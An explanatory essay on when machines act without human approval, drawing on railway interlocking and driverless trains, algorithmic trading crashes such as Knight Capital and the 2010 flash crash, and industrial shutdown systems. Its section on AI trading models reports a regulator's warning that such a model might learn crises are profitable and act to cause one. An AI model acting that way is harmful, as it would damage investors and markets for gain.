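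At junctions, signallers also have to move the points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. Early signallers could signal a train to proceed while the points were set wrongly or while another train was about to cross. In 1856 the English engineer John Saxby patented a mechanical interlocking, in which pulling one lever locks others. A lever that signals a train to proceed stays locked until the points are in position and every conflicting signal is set to stop. A signal box with 20 levers has about a million combinations of lever positions, and the designers work out beforehand which are safe.

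Interlocking removed the unsafe options, which took a safety decision away from people about a century before computers could have made it. The signaller still chooses every route, but the mechanism can veto it, which is level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder with the roles reversed. The fast-first view can't easily explain interlocking, because signallers often had minutes to check their levers and still made mistakes. The calm-first view explains it well if calm means predictable, because the track layout and the list of safe combinations stay the same for years, even though trains come and go all day. The consequences view also explains it, since a needlessly locked lever only delays a train.

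The last part is automatic train protection, which compares a train's speed with the permitted speed and brakes if the driver doesn't. Boston's elevated railway had a simple version in 1901 that stopped trains at red signals. Automatic driving with passengers began about 50 years later, in 1952, on a 770-metre shuttle track in Paris. The consequences view predicts this order. The fast-first view also predicts early automatic braking, because a driver who has missed a signal is unlikely to react in time.

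### Grades of automation

Railway engineers describe who does what on a train with five grades of automation, abbreviated GoA.

| Grade | Who drives | What keeps the track ahead clear | Who handles doors and emergencies on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | A driver, with no automatic protection | The driver's eyes, as on a tram | Staff on the train |
| GoA1 | A driver, with automatic protection | Signalling and the driver's eyes | Staff on the train |
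| GoA2 | A computer, with a driver in the cab | Signalling and the driver's eyes | The driver or other staff |
| GoA3 | A computer | Signalling, plus barriers or sensors | An attendant |
| GoA4 | A computer | Signalling, plus barriers or sensors | Automatic systems and remote staff |

Moving from GoA2 to GoA3 removes the person who watches the track. Signalling can keep trains apart, but it can't detect a child or a cow on the line, so the railway needs another safeguard against hitting them.

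### Driverless metros

The earliest unattended railways had few such intruders. London's Post Office began moving mail in driverless trains through its own tunnels in 1927. Driverless airport shuttles appeared in the 1970s, and metros followed in 1981, when Kobe in Japan opened an automated line. At the end of 2018, 42 cities had 64 GoA4 lines totalling 1,026 kilometres, according to the *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) by UITP, the international public transport association. By the end of 2023, 60 cities had GoA4 lines, totalling 2,279 kilometres, according to UITP's latest worldwide count, *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). Riyadh has since opened six more lines.

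Metros run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, so the platform edge is the main place where people or objects can get onto the track. Many driverless lines make the setting calmer by closing off the edge with doors that open only when a train has stopped behind them. Vancouver leaves the edge open and uses sensors that stop the trains if something falls onto the track.

Owners sometimes add platform doors so that trains can run without drivers, but they usually fence the track whether or not there is a driver. British law has required railways to fence their lines since the 1840s, when every train had a driver. Much of the calm therefore predates driverless trains, and it helps explain why metros went driverless before other railways.

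However, it doesn't explain why most metros still have them. UITP counts a line as a metro only if it has its own right of way, free of road traffic. All 831 lines in the count meet that condition, yet only 14% of them, about 115, run at GoA4.

### Old lines and labour agreements

Part of the reason is that converting an old line to run without drivers costs far more than equipping a new one to do so. Suppose a line employs 150 drivers at £70,000 a year each, a total of £10.5 million a year. If driverless equipment adds £60 million to the cost of a new line, the saved wages cover it in under six years. If converting an existing line costs £400 million, because engineers have to replace trains, signals and platform edges while passengers keep using them, the saved wages take 38 years to cover it. Interest would lengthen both periods, as would moving some of the drivers to station jobs.

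Converting a railway to driverless operation costs less when its trains need replacing anyway. Copenhagen plans to make its suburban S-Bane driverless by 2033, and the 226 new trains are priced at about €3 billion (RailwayNews, *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal*, 2026). Copenhagen would presumably have had to spend much of that on new trains even if it had kept drivers.

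The age of the lines can't be the whole explanation. UITP's regional figures imply that about 23% of metro track in the Middle East and North Africa is automated, compared with 7% in North America. This fits the cost argument, since the Middle Eastern and North African network has more than tripled since 2010, while North America's has grown by only 9%. But Europe's network grew by just 13%, and about 12% of it is automated, the same share as in Asia and the Pacific, where the network more than tripled.

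Labour agreements and politics probably account for some of the rest. Automatic equipment has driven trains on London's Victoria line since 1968, but an operator still sits in the cab. The unions oppose removing operators, and old, narrow tunnels make it hard to evacuate a train without staff, so we can't separate the two explanations from London alone. McMurray (2026) reports in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* that nearly every American mass transit system still requires someone on board, while cities on several other continents run unattended trains. Honolulu is an exception, Los Angeles wants a new automated line, and Washington has advanced a plan for one of its existing lines. The institutional version of the consequences view predicts these differences between countries.

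### Driverless ore trains on open track

The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trains on largely unfenced track in the Pilbara, a hot, thinly populated part of Western Australia. Its AutoHaul system carries iron ore from 16 mines to two ports in trains 2.4 kilometres long. According to Rail Express' *Rio Tinto AutoHaul trains establish WA as global leader for rail technology*, the first driverless delivery came in July 2018, about ten years after the programme began. The company had deployed the system across the 1,700-kilometre network by that December, according to the Western Australian Government's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul*.

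A controller in Perth, 1,500 kilometres away, sets each train's route. Computers then control its speed, keep it apart from other trains and check that nothing is blocking the level crossings (Rio Tinto, *Pilbara AutoHaul train*). The network has 42 public crossings, about one every 40 kilometres (Rail Skills Hub, *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*). Rio Tinto has cameras at all of them and on the locomotives. Staff in Perth can watch the video, but a loaded ore train takes so long to stop that they could rarely prevent a collision with something on the track ahead. RailwayNews' *AutoHaul* describes a three-month pilot of AI obstacle detection.

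AutoHaul, Rio Tinto's driverless ore train system, shows that a line doesn't need fences along its whole length if very few people come near it. Rio Tinto concentrated on the crossings and left the desert between them mostly unchanged. The case supports the view that a setting must already be calm, but other factors also favoured automation there. Ore trains have no passengers to injure or evacuate, and drivers were unusually expensive. Taking them to and from trains in mid-journey used to require almost 1.5 million kilometres of road travel a year.

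The network's best-known accident happened after normal operation had broken down. In May 2024 a loaded train stopped with a mechanical failure, and the train sent to recover it hit it. The collision derailed 22 wagons, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. The mining union said somebody had sent an override command to the wrong train, and workers repairing the disabled train had to run for safety. Rio Tinto replied that its reviews had found the signalling, AutoHaul and its procedures safe (Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision*). If the union is right, the collision happened because people had to override the protection that normally keeps trains apart.

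### Main-line trials in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary railways are harder to automate. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, 2026) contrasts closed metros with regional lines that have ageing equipment, mixed traffic, no trackside barriers and many unprotected level crossings. Europe's standard train protection system was not designed to detect obstacles, so developers add cameras, laser scanners and more precise positioning. They also plan for a remote driver to take over when the automation fails.

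The Czech signalling company AŽD has gone furthest with passengers. Between April and early October 2025, its experimental train EDITA covered more than 3,000 kilometres on a rural line at up to 60 km/h. It stopped for a herd of sheep and for a car that had ignored the signal at a crossing. AŽD recorded no software or control faults, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that the fault rate is probably below 1 per 1,000 kilometres. Ten trips a day on this 24-kilometre line would cover 1,000 kilometres in about four days.

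Digital Journal reported in August 2025 that Czech law still required a driver to supervise EDITA. Further trials ended with a live demonstration in June 2026. In *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic*, Kampík describes a change at level crossings that lets the system intervene up to 12 seconds earlier. At 60 km/h, a train covers 200 metres in that time, about its whole braking distance. AŽD wants to run a daily autonomous service on another line by 2030.

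In 2026, a Siemens train at a test centre in Germany drove itself from a siding to a platform and back at no more than 40 km/h. The same project tried obstacle detection on Stuttgart's suburban network, but only in shadow mode, where the software analyses the track without controlling the train (Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026)). Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* concludes that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible, but the tests support a narrower conclusion because the train that drove itself was not on the open network. Claij (2026), in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*, mentions a similar Dutch test in 2023, which covered a few kilometres without passengers.

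Low speeds help because they bring the braking distance within range of the sensors. Japan's Shinkansen lines can be automated at much higher speeds because barriers keep people out and there are no level crossings. JR East's *新幹線にドライバレス運転を導入します* (2024) announces driverless Shinkansen trains, starting with empty ones due to run at GoA4 over the 5.1 kilometres between Niigata station and its depot in fiscal 2029. JR East hopes to run passenger trains at GoA3 and empty trains at GoA4 between Tokyo and Niigata in the mid-2030s.

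Under this plan, both kinds of train would use the same track, so dynamism can't explain why only one of them needs an attendant. The passengers explain the difference, which supports the consequences view. When comparing the Shinkansen with an ordinary line that has level crossings, however, predictability matters more than speed.

### The Yokohama train that ran backwards

On 1 June 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Seaside Line left the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction. It hit the buffers at about 25 km/h, injuring 17 of its 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously. Nothing unusual had happened around the train, which was on time, and the platform had gates.

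The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the accident to a cable that carried the "outbound" command to the motors. Vibration had rubbed the cable against a metal edge until it failed, about an hour before the accident. The next inbound trip went normally because inbound commands used a different cable. At Shin-Sugita, the control system sent the outbound command, but it never reached the motors, which kept the last direction, inbound, in memory. A separate circuit indicated that the direction had changed, so the control system started the train.

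The train protection system did not help. The train stayed below the 40 km/h speed limit at that point. A stricter limit applied near the buffers, but the system detected the train there through an antenna at the train's outbound end, which was now the rear. The antenna had to travel 24.6 metres to reach the protected section, but the front of the train was about 24.5 metres from the buffers.

The train moved for about eight seconds before the collision. If it accelerated steadily and a driver could have slowed it by 1 metre per second every second, braking within about five seconds of the train starting to move would have prevented the collision. A driver would probably have noticed at once that the train was going backwards. The fast-first view therefore doesn't justify having had no driver on board. When service resumed, the company put drivers on the trains and ran about 60% of the usual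 number, as Japan Today's *Driverless trains back on track in Yokohama with drivers* reports.

A calm setting doesn't protect against unexpected faults in the train itself. The accident was the line's first since it opened in 1989, but the type of train had entered service only in 2011. The older trains' record was no evidence about the new trains' wiring, just as an AI agent's record is poor evidence about the model that replaces it. The investigators found that the operator and the two manufacturers had not done enough to check that they understood the design in the same way.

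### What staff still do, and when stopping is safe

The Yokohama dispatchers had no warning before the train left. They learned what had happened from an emergency-brake indication, a passenger's call and the station staff. Staff boarded within about three minutes and opened a platform gate that happened to line up with a train door. Driverless lines still need people to do this kind of work and to reroute trains around a blockage. Community of Metros' *Metro Automation*, a study of operators' experience, lists staffing and emergency management among the preparations for running old lines at GoA4.

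Remote staff can also make a situation worse if they don't know what has happened. After an earthquake derailed a driverless train in Tokyo in 2021, a dispatcher switched the power back on to move the train to the next station, and sparks and smoke came from under the floor.

Unlike an aircraft, a train can usually reach a safe state by stopping, which may be part of the reason that metros have run without drivers for decades while airliners still have two pilots. But main-line trains can stop too, so closed track better explains why metros lost their drivers first.

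Stopping isn't always enough, either. Passengers can't wait long in a burning train in a tunnel, and a heavy train has to stay stopped. In November 2018 a 42,500-tonne ore train ran away in the Pilbara. It had a human driver. ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022) lists unclear communication of a safety-critical action to drivers among the causes. The railway eventually derailed the train on purpose, destroying two locomotives, 245 ore cars and 2 kilometres of track.

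## Trading: why machines act alone in a fast and unpredictable setting

A railway company can close off its line, but a trading firm can't keep other traders out of the market or stop prices from moving. Prices move quickly and unpredictably after surprising news, yet people mostly stopped approving trades before long. This makes trading the hardest case for the calm-first view, which implies that they would have kept approving trades for a long time.

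ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, describes professional trading without computer algorithms as an exception (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). It counts a trade as algorithmic if a computer decides the order's timing, price, size or any other detail except which exchange to send it to. This applies even if a person approves the order before it goes out, so ESMA's description covers some firms that work this way.

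### From signal to trade

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015 to trace orders through the exchange. When a share's price changes, the exchange publishes the change and a trading firm's computer sends an order in response. A gateway at the exchange checks the order, a sequencer puts it in a queue, and a matching engine compares it with the offers already waiting. If the prices fit, the engine makes the trade, and the exchange reports it to both firms and to the public.

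A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. The table shows how much trading fits into that time. The London figures come from Aquilina and colleagues, and the microwave figure from Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*.

| Event | Time | How many fit into a quarter of a second |
|---|---|---|
| A microwave signal travels from Chicago to New York and back | 8.5 milliseconds | 29 |
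| The London exchange handles an order and reports the result | About 150 microseconds (median) | 1,700 |
| The fastest trader responds to a report from the exchange | 29 microseconds | 8,600 |
| The winner of a race to trade beats the first loser | 5 to 10 microseconds (the most common margin) | 25,000 to 50,000 |

Exchanges have become faster since 2015. Digital AI Finance's *Latency & Performance* puts the fastest reaction at Germany's Deutsche Börse at about 2.8 microseconds. The same publisher's *Quick Reference* gives the exchange's traffic in April 2025 as 1.25 billion requests a day. A person approving one request every second, without sleeping, would need about 40 years to get through a single day's requests.

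### Decisions that take days

People still choose a firm's strategy, how much capital to risk and what limits to set. The fast-first view predicts this, because people can take days over these choices even in the fastest market.

However, firms have also automated work that isn't urgent. Selling a large holding can take hours, because a program splits the sale into many small orders to avoid pushing the price down. Traders used to enter these orders by hand and could still approve each one, so lack of time doesn't explain the automation. The consequences view explains it better, since each order is small and a trader can see within minutes whether the program is getting reasonable prices.

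### How machines made the market faster

Automated traders created much of the speed that now rules out human approval. Suppose a trader offers to sell shares in a US stock index fund for $100.00 each, and a price change in Chicago then makes them worth $100.05. Until the trader withdraws the offer, anybody can buy the shares and gain five cents on each. A trader who takes a quarter of a second to react will nearly always lose to a computer that takes 29 microseconds. To avoid such losses, the trader has to automate withdrawals, charge more for every trade, or leave the market.

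Aquilina and colleagues found about one race of this kind per minute in each of London's 100 largest stocks. The average race was worth only about £2, but a trader who held the outdated offer every time would lose roughly £1,000 a day in one stock. Each firm that speeds up forces its rivals to do the same. In about a decade, firms went from measuring races in milliseconds to microseconds and even nanoseconds.

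Budish, Cramton and Shim blame these speed races on the design of exchanges, which handle orders one at a time in order of arrival. An exchange could instead collect orders for a short interval and match them all together, so that arriving five microseconds earlier would bring no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would reduce what investors pay to trade by 17%. Matching orders in batches would not bring back human approval unless the interval were long enough for a person to read an order.

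The fast-first view does not fully explain why firms automated trading. People on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s, so firms began to automate while the market moved at a speed that people could manage. Most of the fall in trading costs came in those early years. Cheaper trading is a better explanation than speed for why firms gave up human approval, although speed does explain why it could not return.

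Today's market is fast partly because machines trade autonomously, so measuring its speed now can't show that speed led to autonomy. Similarly, a railway may be fenced partly because its trains run autonomously.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US shares and futures, investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report. Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in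 about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size, done partly by hand, had taken the company more than five hours.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell very quickly, and they soon began selling the contracts, often to one another. Under the 9% rule, every 1,000 contracts they traded required another 90 sales, even if no long-term buyer had appeared. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price steadied soon after trading resumed.

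Individual shares kept falling. Many firms' systems had paused automatically so that people could assess the situation. Some firms switched to manual trading but couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. With few buyers left, some orders traded against placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, at prices as low as one cent and as high as $100,000. By about 3:00 p.m. most prices had recovered.

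Pausing was safe for each firm but not for the market, because sellers could find no buyers when many firms paused at once. The exchange's five-second pause avoided this problem by stopping buyers and sellers together. The company that started the sale had much more time to act than any single trade allowed. Its program ran until about 2:51, so a supervisor watching prices had several minutes to switch it off.

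### Disputes about the cause

In 2015 the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of helping to cause the crash by spoofing, or placing orders he planned to cancel in order to mislead other traders. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders that day. Spoof orders from one of his programs made up 20% to 29% of all displayed sell orders, but they disappeared at 2:40 p.m., about a minute before the steepest fall began.

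Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, considered it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash, because orders so far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. Their data fitted the regulators' explanation of a large, badly timed sale in a nervous market. They also found that reports of some trades reached the market later and later as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled late, and the recovery started immediately. They could not tell whether the old data had frightened traders away or the rush of trading had delayed the data.

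Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders responded to price changes much as they had on the three previous days. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Menkveld and Yueshen's paper, also titled *The Flash Crash*, suggests that the trading that normally keeps prices aligned between markets had broken down. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen estimates that the breakdown cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and adds that the true cause remains unknown.

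The disagreement is a reason to doubt that later review can make up for lost control. Investigators had years to study unusually detailed records of trades and orders, some accurate to the millisecond, and still could not agree on what had gone wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The code split customers' orders into smaller ones and stopped once it had filled the original order. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted completed trades, without testing whether the old code still worked.

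In late July 2012 a technician at Knight Capital installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held old trading code. The new software reused a setting that had once switched that code on. When trading opened, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated the old code, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. From 212 customer orders it made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. This left Knight with unintended holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and unintended short positions of $3.15 billion in others.

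People had time to prevent this, because an internal system started sending staff e-mails that mentioned the fault at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. It sent 97 of them, but they weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the opening, but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Technicians then removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made the problem worse by activating the old code there too.

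In the time-window condition, the main difficulty was the time people needed to understand the fault, as it had been for the crew of flight 447. An automatic limit could have stopped the orders without anyone understanding the fault. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could stop orders. If the positions grew steadily, a cut-off at $100 million would have stopped trading after about 40 seconds. If the loss grew in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $7 million.

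### Limits, halts and kill switches

Regulators now rely mostly on controls that restrict what the machine can do, rather than on people who approve each trade.

| Control | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Rejects an order before it reaches the exchange | A US rule adopted in 2010 covers orders that exceed a firm's capital limits, have the wrong price or size, or look like duplicates |
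| Price band | Prevents trades too far from a share's recent price | US exchanges use the average over the previous five minutes, and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band |
| Market-wide halt | Stops trading in all shares | A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 normally stops US trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day |
| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's waiting orders at once | EU rules require every firm that trades by algorithm to have one |
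| Testing | Looks for faults before the software trades | EU firms test a strategy before using it and after any material change |

The 2010 crash prompted some of these controls. That June, US regulators began pausing trading in large companies' shares for five minutes after a 10% move within five minutes. Price bands later replaced those pauses. The market-wide halts had not triggered during the crash because the market as a whole had not fallen far enough.

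Rules alone are not enough. The US rule on pre-trade limits had applied to Knight for about a year, and the company had concluded that it complied. In its review, Knight listed its existing controls without considering what would happen if its order-sending software malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

These controls have moved people's work from approving trades to setting limits and deciding when to stop the system. EU rules still require staff to monitor algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. At Knight's rate, the software would have made over 7,000 trades in five seconds, so the person who receives the alert can limit the damage but not prevent it. On INSYTE's scales, a trading system like this is highly independent of intervention in individual trades but much less independent of oversight.

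Human approval can also be a weaker control than an automatic block. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created a $444 billion order. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. A warning appeared on the screen, but the trader could dismiss it without reading it all. A program had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe by the time the trader cancelled the rest. ESMA later reviewed pre-trade controls across the EU and found that most firms had them, but their quality varied.

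### AI models that trade

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading firms' AI models might take similar positions and react alike in a crisis, making it worse. A model might also learn that crises are profitable and act to cause one. A limit on each firm would not necessarily prevent either problem, because all the firms could sell at once while each stayed within its limit. A market-wide halt could at least interrupt the selling.

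The Central Bank of Ireland passed ESMA's non-binding briefing on to firms in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). ESMA applies the existing testing rules to AI in the briefing, so that firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. A firm that retrains its model every night would therefore face the invoice operator's problem, because its evidence would go out of date almost as soon as the firm collected it.

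Some people already let AI agents trade cryptocurrency, but agents built on large language models can take many seconds to respond, which is far too slow for races between exchanges. These agents are more likely to take over research and the choice of strategy, the slow decisions that people still make. Speed gives firms no reason to stop requiring human approval for those decisions.

### How far small and reversible losses explain the early autonomy

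The exchanges' power to cancel trades explains little of why machines trade alone. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40 p.m., in 286 securities, as the SEC's chairman testified that month. So somebody who sold a $40 share for $17 had to accept the loss. The exchanges chose the 60% threshold after the market closed, so traders could not have relied on it. Cancellation also doesn't protect a firm from most of its own mistakes, as Knight's loss shows.

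A trader can also reverse a mistaken purchase by selling the shares, usually at a small loss if the market is working normally. In Aquilina and colleagues' data, the winner had lost money one second after about a fifth of races. The average race was worth £2, so a firm could afford many such mistakes, and it could measure them almost immediately. This supports the consequences view for individual trades.

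The race data also support a partial defence of the calm-first view. One firm was the first to succeed or the first to fail in about 39% of the races in London's 100 largest stocks, or roughly 21,000 a day. It could collect the 6,000 results needed to test for a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 in about two and a half hours, so the results could be useful even if conditions changed every day. The right response was also more predictable than the price, since an offer that is clearly too cheap is worth buying whatever happens next. But results from one program are not independent, as when a single mistake produced Knight's 4 million trades.

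The small cost of each trade is reassuring only if total losses are limited, and regulators imposed many of those limits late. US regulators adopted their rule on pre-trade limits in November 2010, years after machines had taken over most trading. Firms already had their own limits, but the Knight case shows how poorly some of them worked. Bounded losses therefore better explain why regulators have let machines keep trading than why firms first let them start. The limits also don't cover everyone who can lose money, because Knight's orders moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and other investors traded at those prices.

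## Industrial control: what stays with people when fast control is automated

Knight Capital had no automatic cut-off that could stop its orders before anyone understood the fault. Chemical plants and power stations have had such cut-offs for decades. They also have controllers that make small corrections all day and operators who deal with whatever the machines can't handle, so work within a single plant happens at very different speeds.

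A distillation column is a tall tower that separates a mixed liquid by boiling it. The part that boils more easily leaves at the top as vapour, and the rest collects at the bottom and drains through a valve.

| Layer | Time scale | Work on a distillation column | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback control | Seconds or less for most flows and pressures | Adjusting valves to keep flows, pressures and levels steady | A controller |
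| Automatic shutdown | Seconds | Cutting off the feed if the liquid rises too high | A separate safety system |
| Operation | Minutes to hours | Answering alarms, changing targets, working valves by hand | Operators |
| Planning | Hours to days | Choosing what to make and when to stop for maintenance | Engineers and managers |

### How a feedback controller works

Suppose the bottom of the column should stay half full. Liquid flows in at 1,000 litres a minute, and the outlet valve releases 20 litres a minute for each 1% that it is open, so the flows balance when it is 50% open. Every 100 litres gained or lost changes the level by one percentage point. A simple controller reads the level once a minute and sets the valve by this rule:

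valve opening = 50% + 2 × (level − 50%)

If the inflow jumps to 1,200 litres a minute, the level reaches 52% after one minute. The controller opens the valve to 54%, which releases 1,080 litres a minute, so the level rises by only 1.2 points in the next minute and 0.72 in the minute after. It settles at 55%, with the valve 60% open and outflow equal to inflow. To bring the level back to 50%, engineers add a second term that keeps opening the valve while the level is too high. A third term responds to how quickly the level is changing. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, traces this three-part design, known as PID control, to 1922.

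Real controllers usually repeat the calculation every second or faster, and some pressures change too quickly for a person to control. But the column in this example would take 25 minutes to fill if nobody touched the valve, so a person could correct the level in time. Speed therefore doesn't explain why engineers automated slow loops too. The consequences view does, because a gauge shows the result of each correction and the next one can undo a bad one. A calm-first view based on predictability also explains it, since the level responds to the valve in the same way every time.

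### Why the shutdown system is simple and separate

A controller depends on its gauge. If a column's level gauge sticks at 50%, the controller leaves the valve half open while the column fills, and the operator's screen shows nothing wrong. A shutdown system guards against this with its own gauge and a much simpler rule, such as closing the feed valve if the level passes 90%.

Suppose the controller fails to control the level once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, the column overfills about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose they share a gauge that causes a fifth of the controller's failures. Those failures also disable the shutdown system, so the column overfills about once in 48 years.

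A rule with one measurement and one action is easy to test and needs no diagnosis. Engineers let it act without approval because an operator may respond too late, and because a needless shutdown mostly just means lost production, although restarting the plant carries some danger.

### The 30-minute rule in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have turned the time window into a rule for dividing work between machines and people. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically if a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes. The plant should stay safe for that long without any help from its operators. If they have to act later, the designer must show that they will finish in time:

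the longer of 30 minutes and the crew's detection and understanding time + action time ≤ time window

Suppose an emergency tank can cool a reactor for 50 minutes after the alarm. The crew needs 12 minutes to diagnose the fault and 10 to connect another water supply. Under the rule, this counts as 40 minutes, so the design passes. A design with a 35-minute tank would fail, even though the crew would probably finish in 22. The designer would then have to fit a larger tank or automate the connection.

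ONR based the 30-minute rule on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand what is happening, rather than on measurements of how long operators need. Because of this risk of mistakes, operators should also not be able to cancel a correct automatic response. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the reactor's condition and cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, and part of the core melted. Operators may still start a safety system early, or step in if it fails.

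Britain and the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association both use 30 minutes as the time before a design can rely on people, but the association counts from the event that causes the accident and Britain counts from the first indication to the operator. If the alarm takes five minutes to appear, a designer can rely on people from minute 30 under the association's rule and from minute 35 under Britain's. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as a possible minimum for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site. Britain has no fixed figure for actions outside the control room, and designers there add the time needed for communication and travel.

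ONR accepts shorter times for simple jobs. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already paying attention, and the right response is always to stop.

The rule strongly supports the fast-first view, because it assigns urgent work to machines and leaves people only what can wait. However, it covers accidents that the designers have foreseen and can prepare for. ONR does not apply the 30-minute expectation to severe accidents beyond those, although it tells inspectors to treat any reliance on early human action there with considerable caution. When an accident is unpredictable enough, a plan may have to rely on people even in the first half hour.

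### The Texas City explosion

People still start plants, shut them down for maintenance, repair them, and sort through floods of alarms when something goes wrong. In the 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, or about one every two and a half seconds, which is too fast for anyone to diagnose a fault.

Start-up is especially dangerous. In its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board cites one industry estimate that accidents are five times more likely during start-up than in normal running, and another that they are ten times more likely. The explosion it investigated, at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, killed 15 people and injured 180.

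While restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance, operators pumped liquid into it for over three hours. Almost none left because the operator at the controls had closed the outlet valve, believing he had instructions not to send the liquid to storage. The tower's gauge covered only part of the lowest 2.7 metres, and its reading fell as the tower filled.

| Time | Height of liquid in the tower | Gauge reading, as a share of its range |
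|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 20 metres | 93% |
| 11:50 a.m. | 30 metres | 88% |
| 12:42 p.m. | 43 metres | 80% |
| 1:04 p.m. | 48 metres | 78% |

The gauge relied on the liquid's density, so once liquid had covered it completely, the reading dropped as the liquid warmed and became less dense. The operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked right. A second high-level alarm failed to sound, and the window for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read.

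The control system showed the flow into the unit and the flow out of it on separate screens. About 20,000 barrels a day were going in, and a faulty reading showed 4,100 coming out. Even with that error, subtracting one figure from the other would have shown the tower gaining more than 600 barrels an hour.

Shortly before 1 p.m., hot liquid finally began to leave through the outlet, warming the incoming feed in a heat exchanger. The liquid in the tower expanded and began to boil, and at 1:14 it overflowed. Some of it escaped from a vent stack, and the vapour exploded six minutes later.

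The operators had hours to act, but no accurate sign of trouble. The tower also had no automatic cutoff for the feed when the level was too high. Its furnace did shut down automatically if too little liquid flowed through it, and operators overfilled the tower partly to avoid losing that flow. In 15 of the 19 start-ups over five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range. An automatic shutdown that protects against only one of two opposite dangers can therefore lead people to behave less safely.

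The CSB traces the accident to failures at every level of the company, including budget cuts, poor training and instruments left unrepaired. The operator at the controls had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The accident fits Bainbridge's objection that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job, but it doesn't show that a machine should run the whole start-up. An automatic cut-off with a working gauge would have been enough to stop the feed. British investigators had recommended such a cut-off after Milford Haven, where liquid had also flowed into a tower for hours with the outlet shut.

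### Controllers that learn

Google's data centres are an early example of machines taking over work that conventional controllers couldn't handle. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind reported that following a learned model's recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Operators found the recommendations laborious to carry out by hand, and by 2018 Google was letting the system act directly. Every five minutes it chose settings predicted to save energy within safety limits, and the local control system checked them before applying them. Operators could take back control at any time, and savings averaged about 30%. Somebody could have approved a change every five minutes, so the limits on each change explain the move to direct control better than the fast-first view does.

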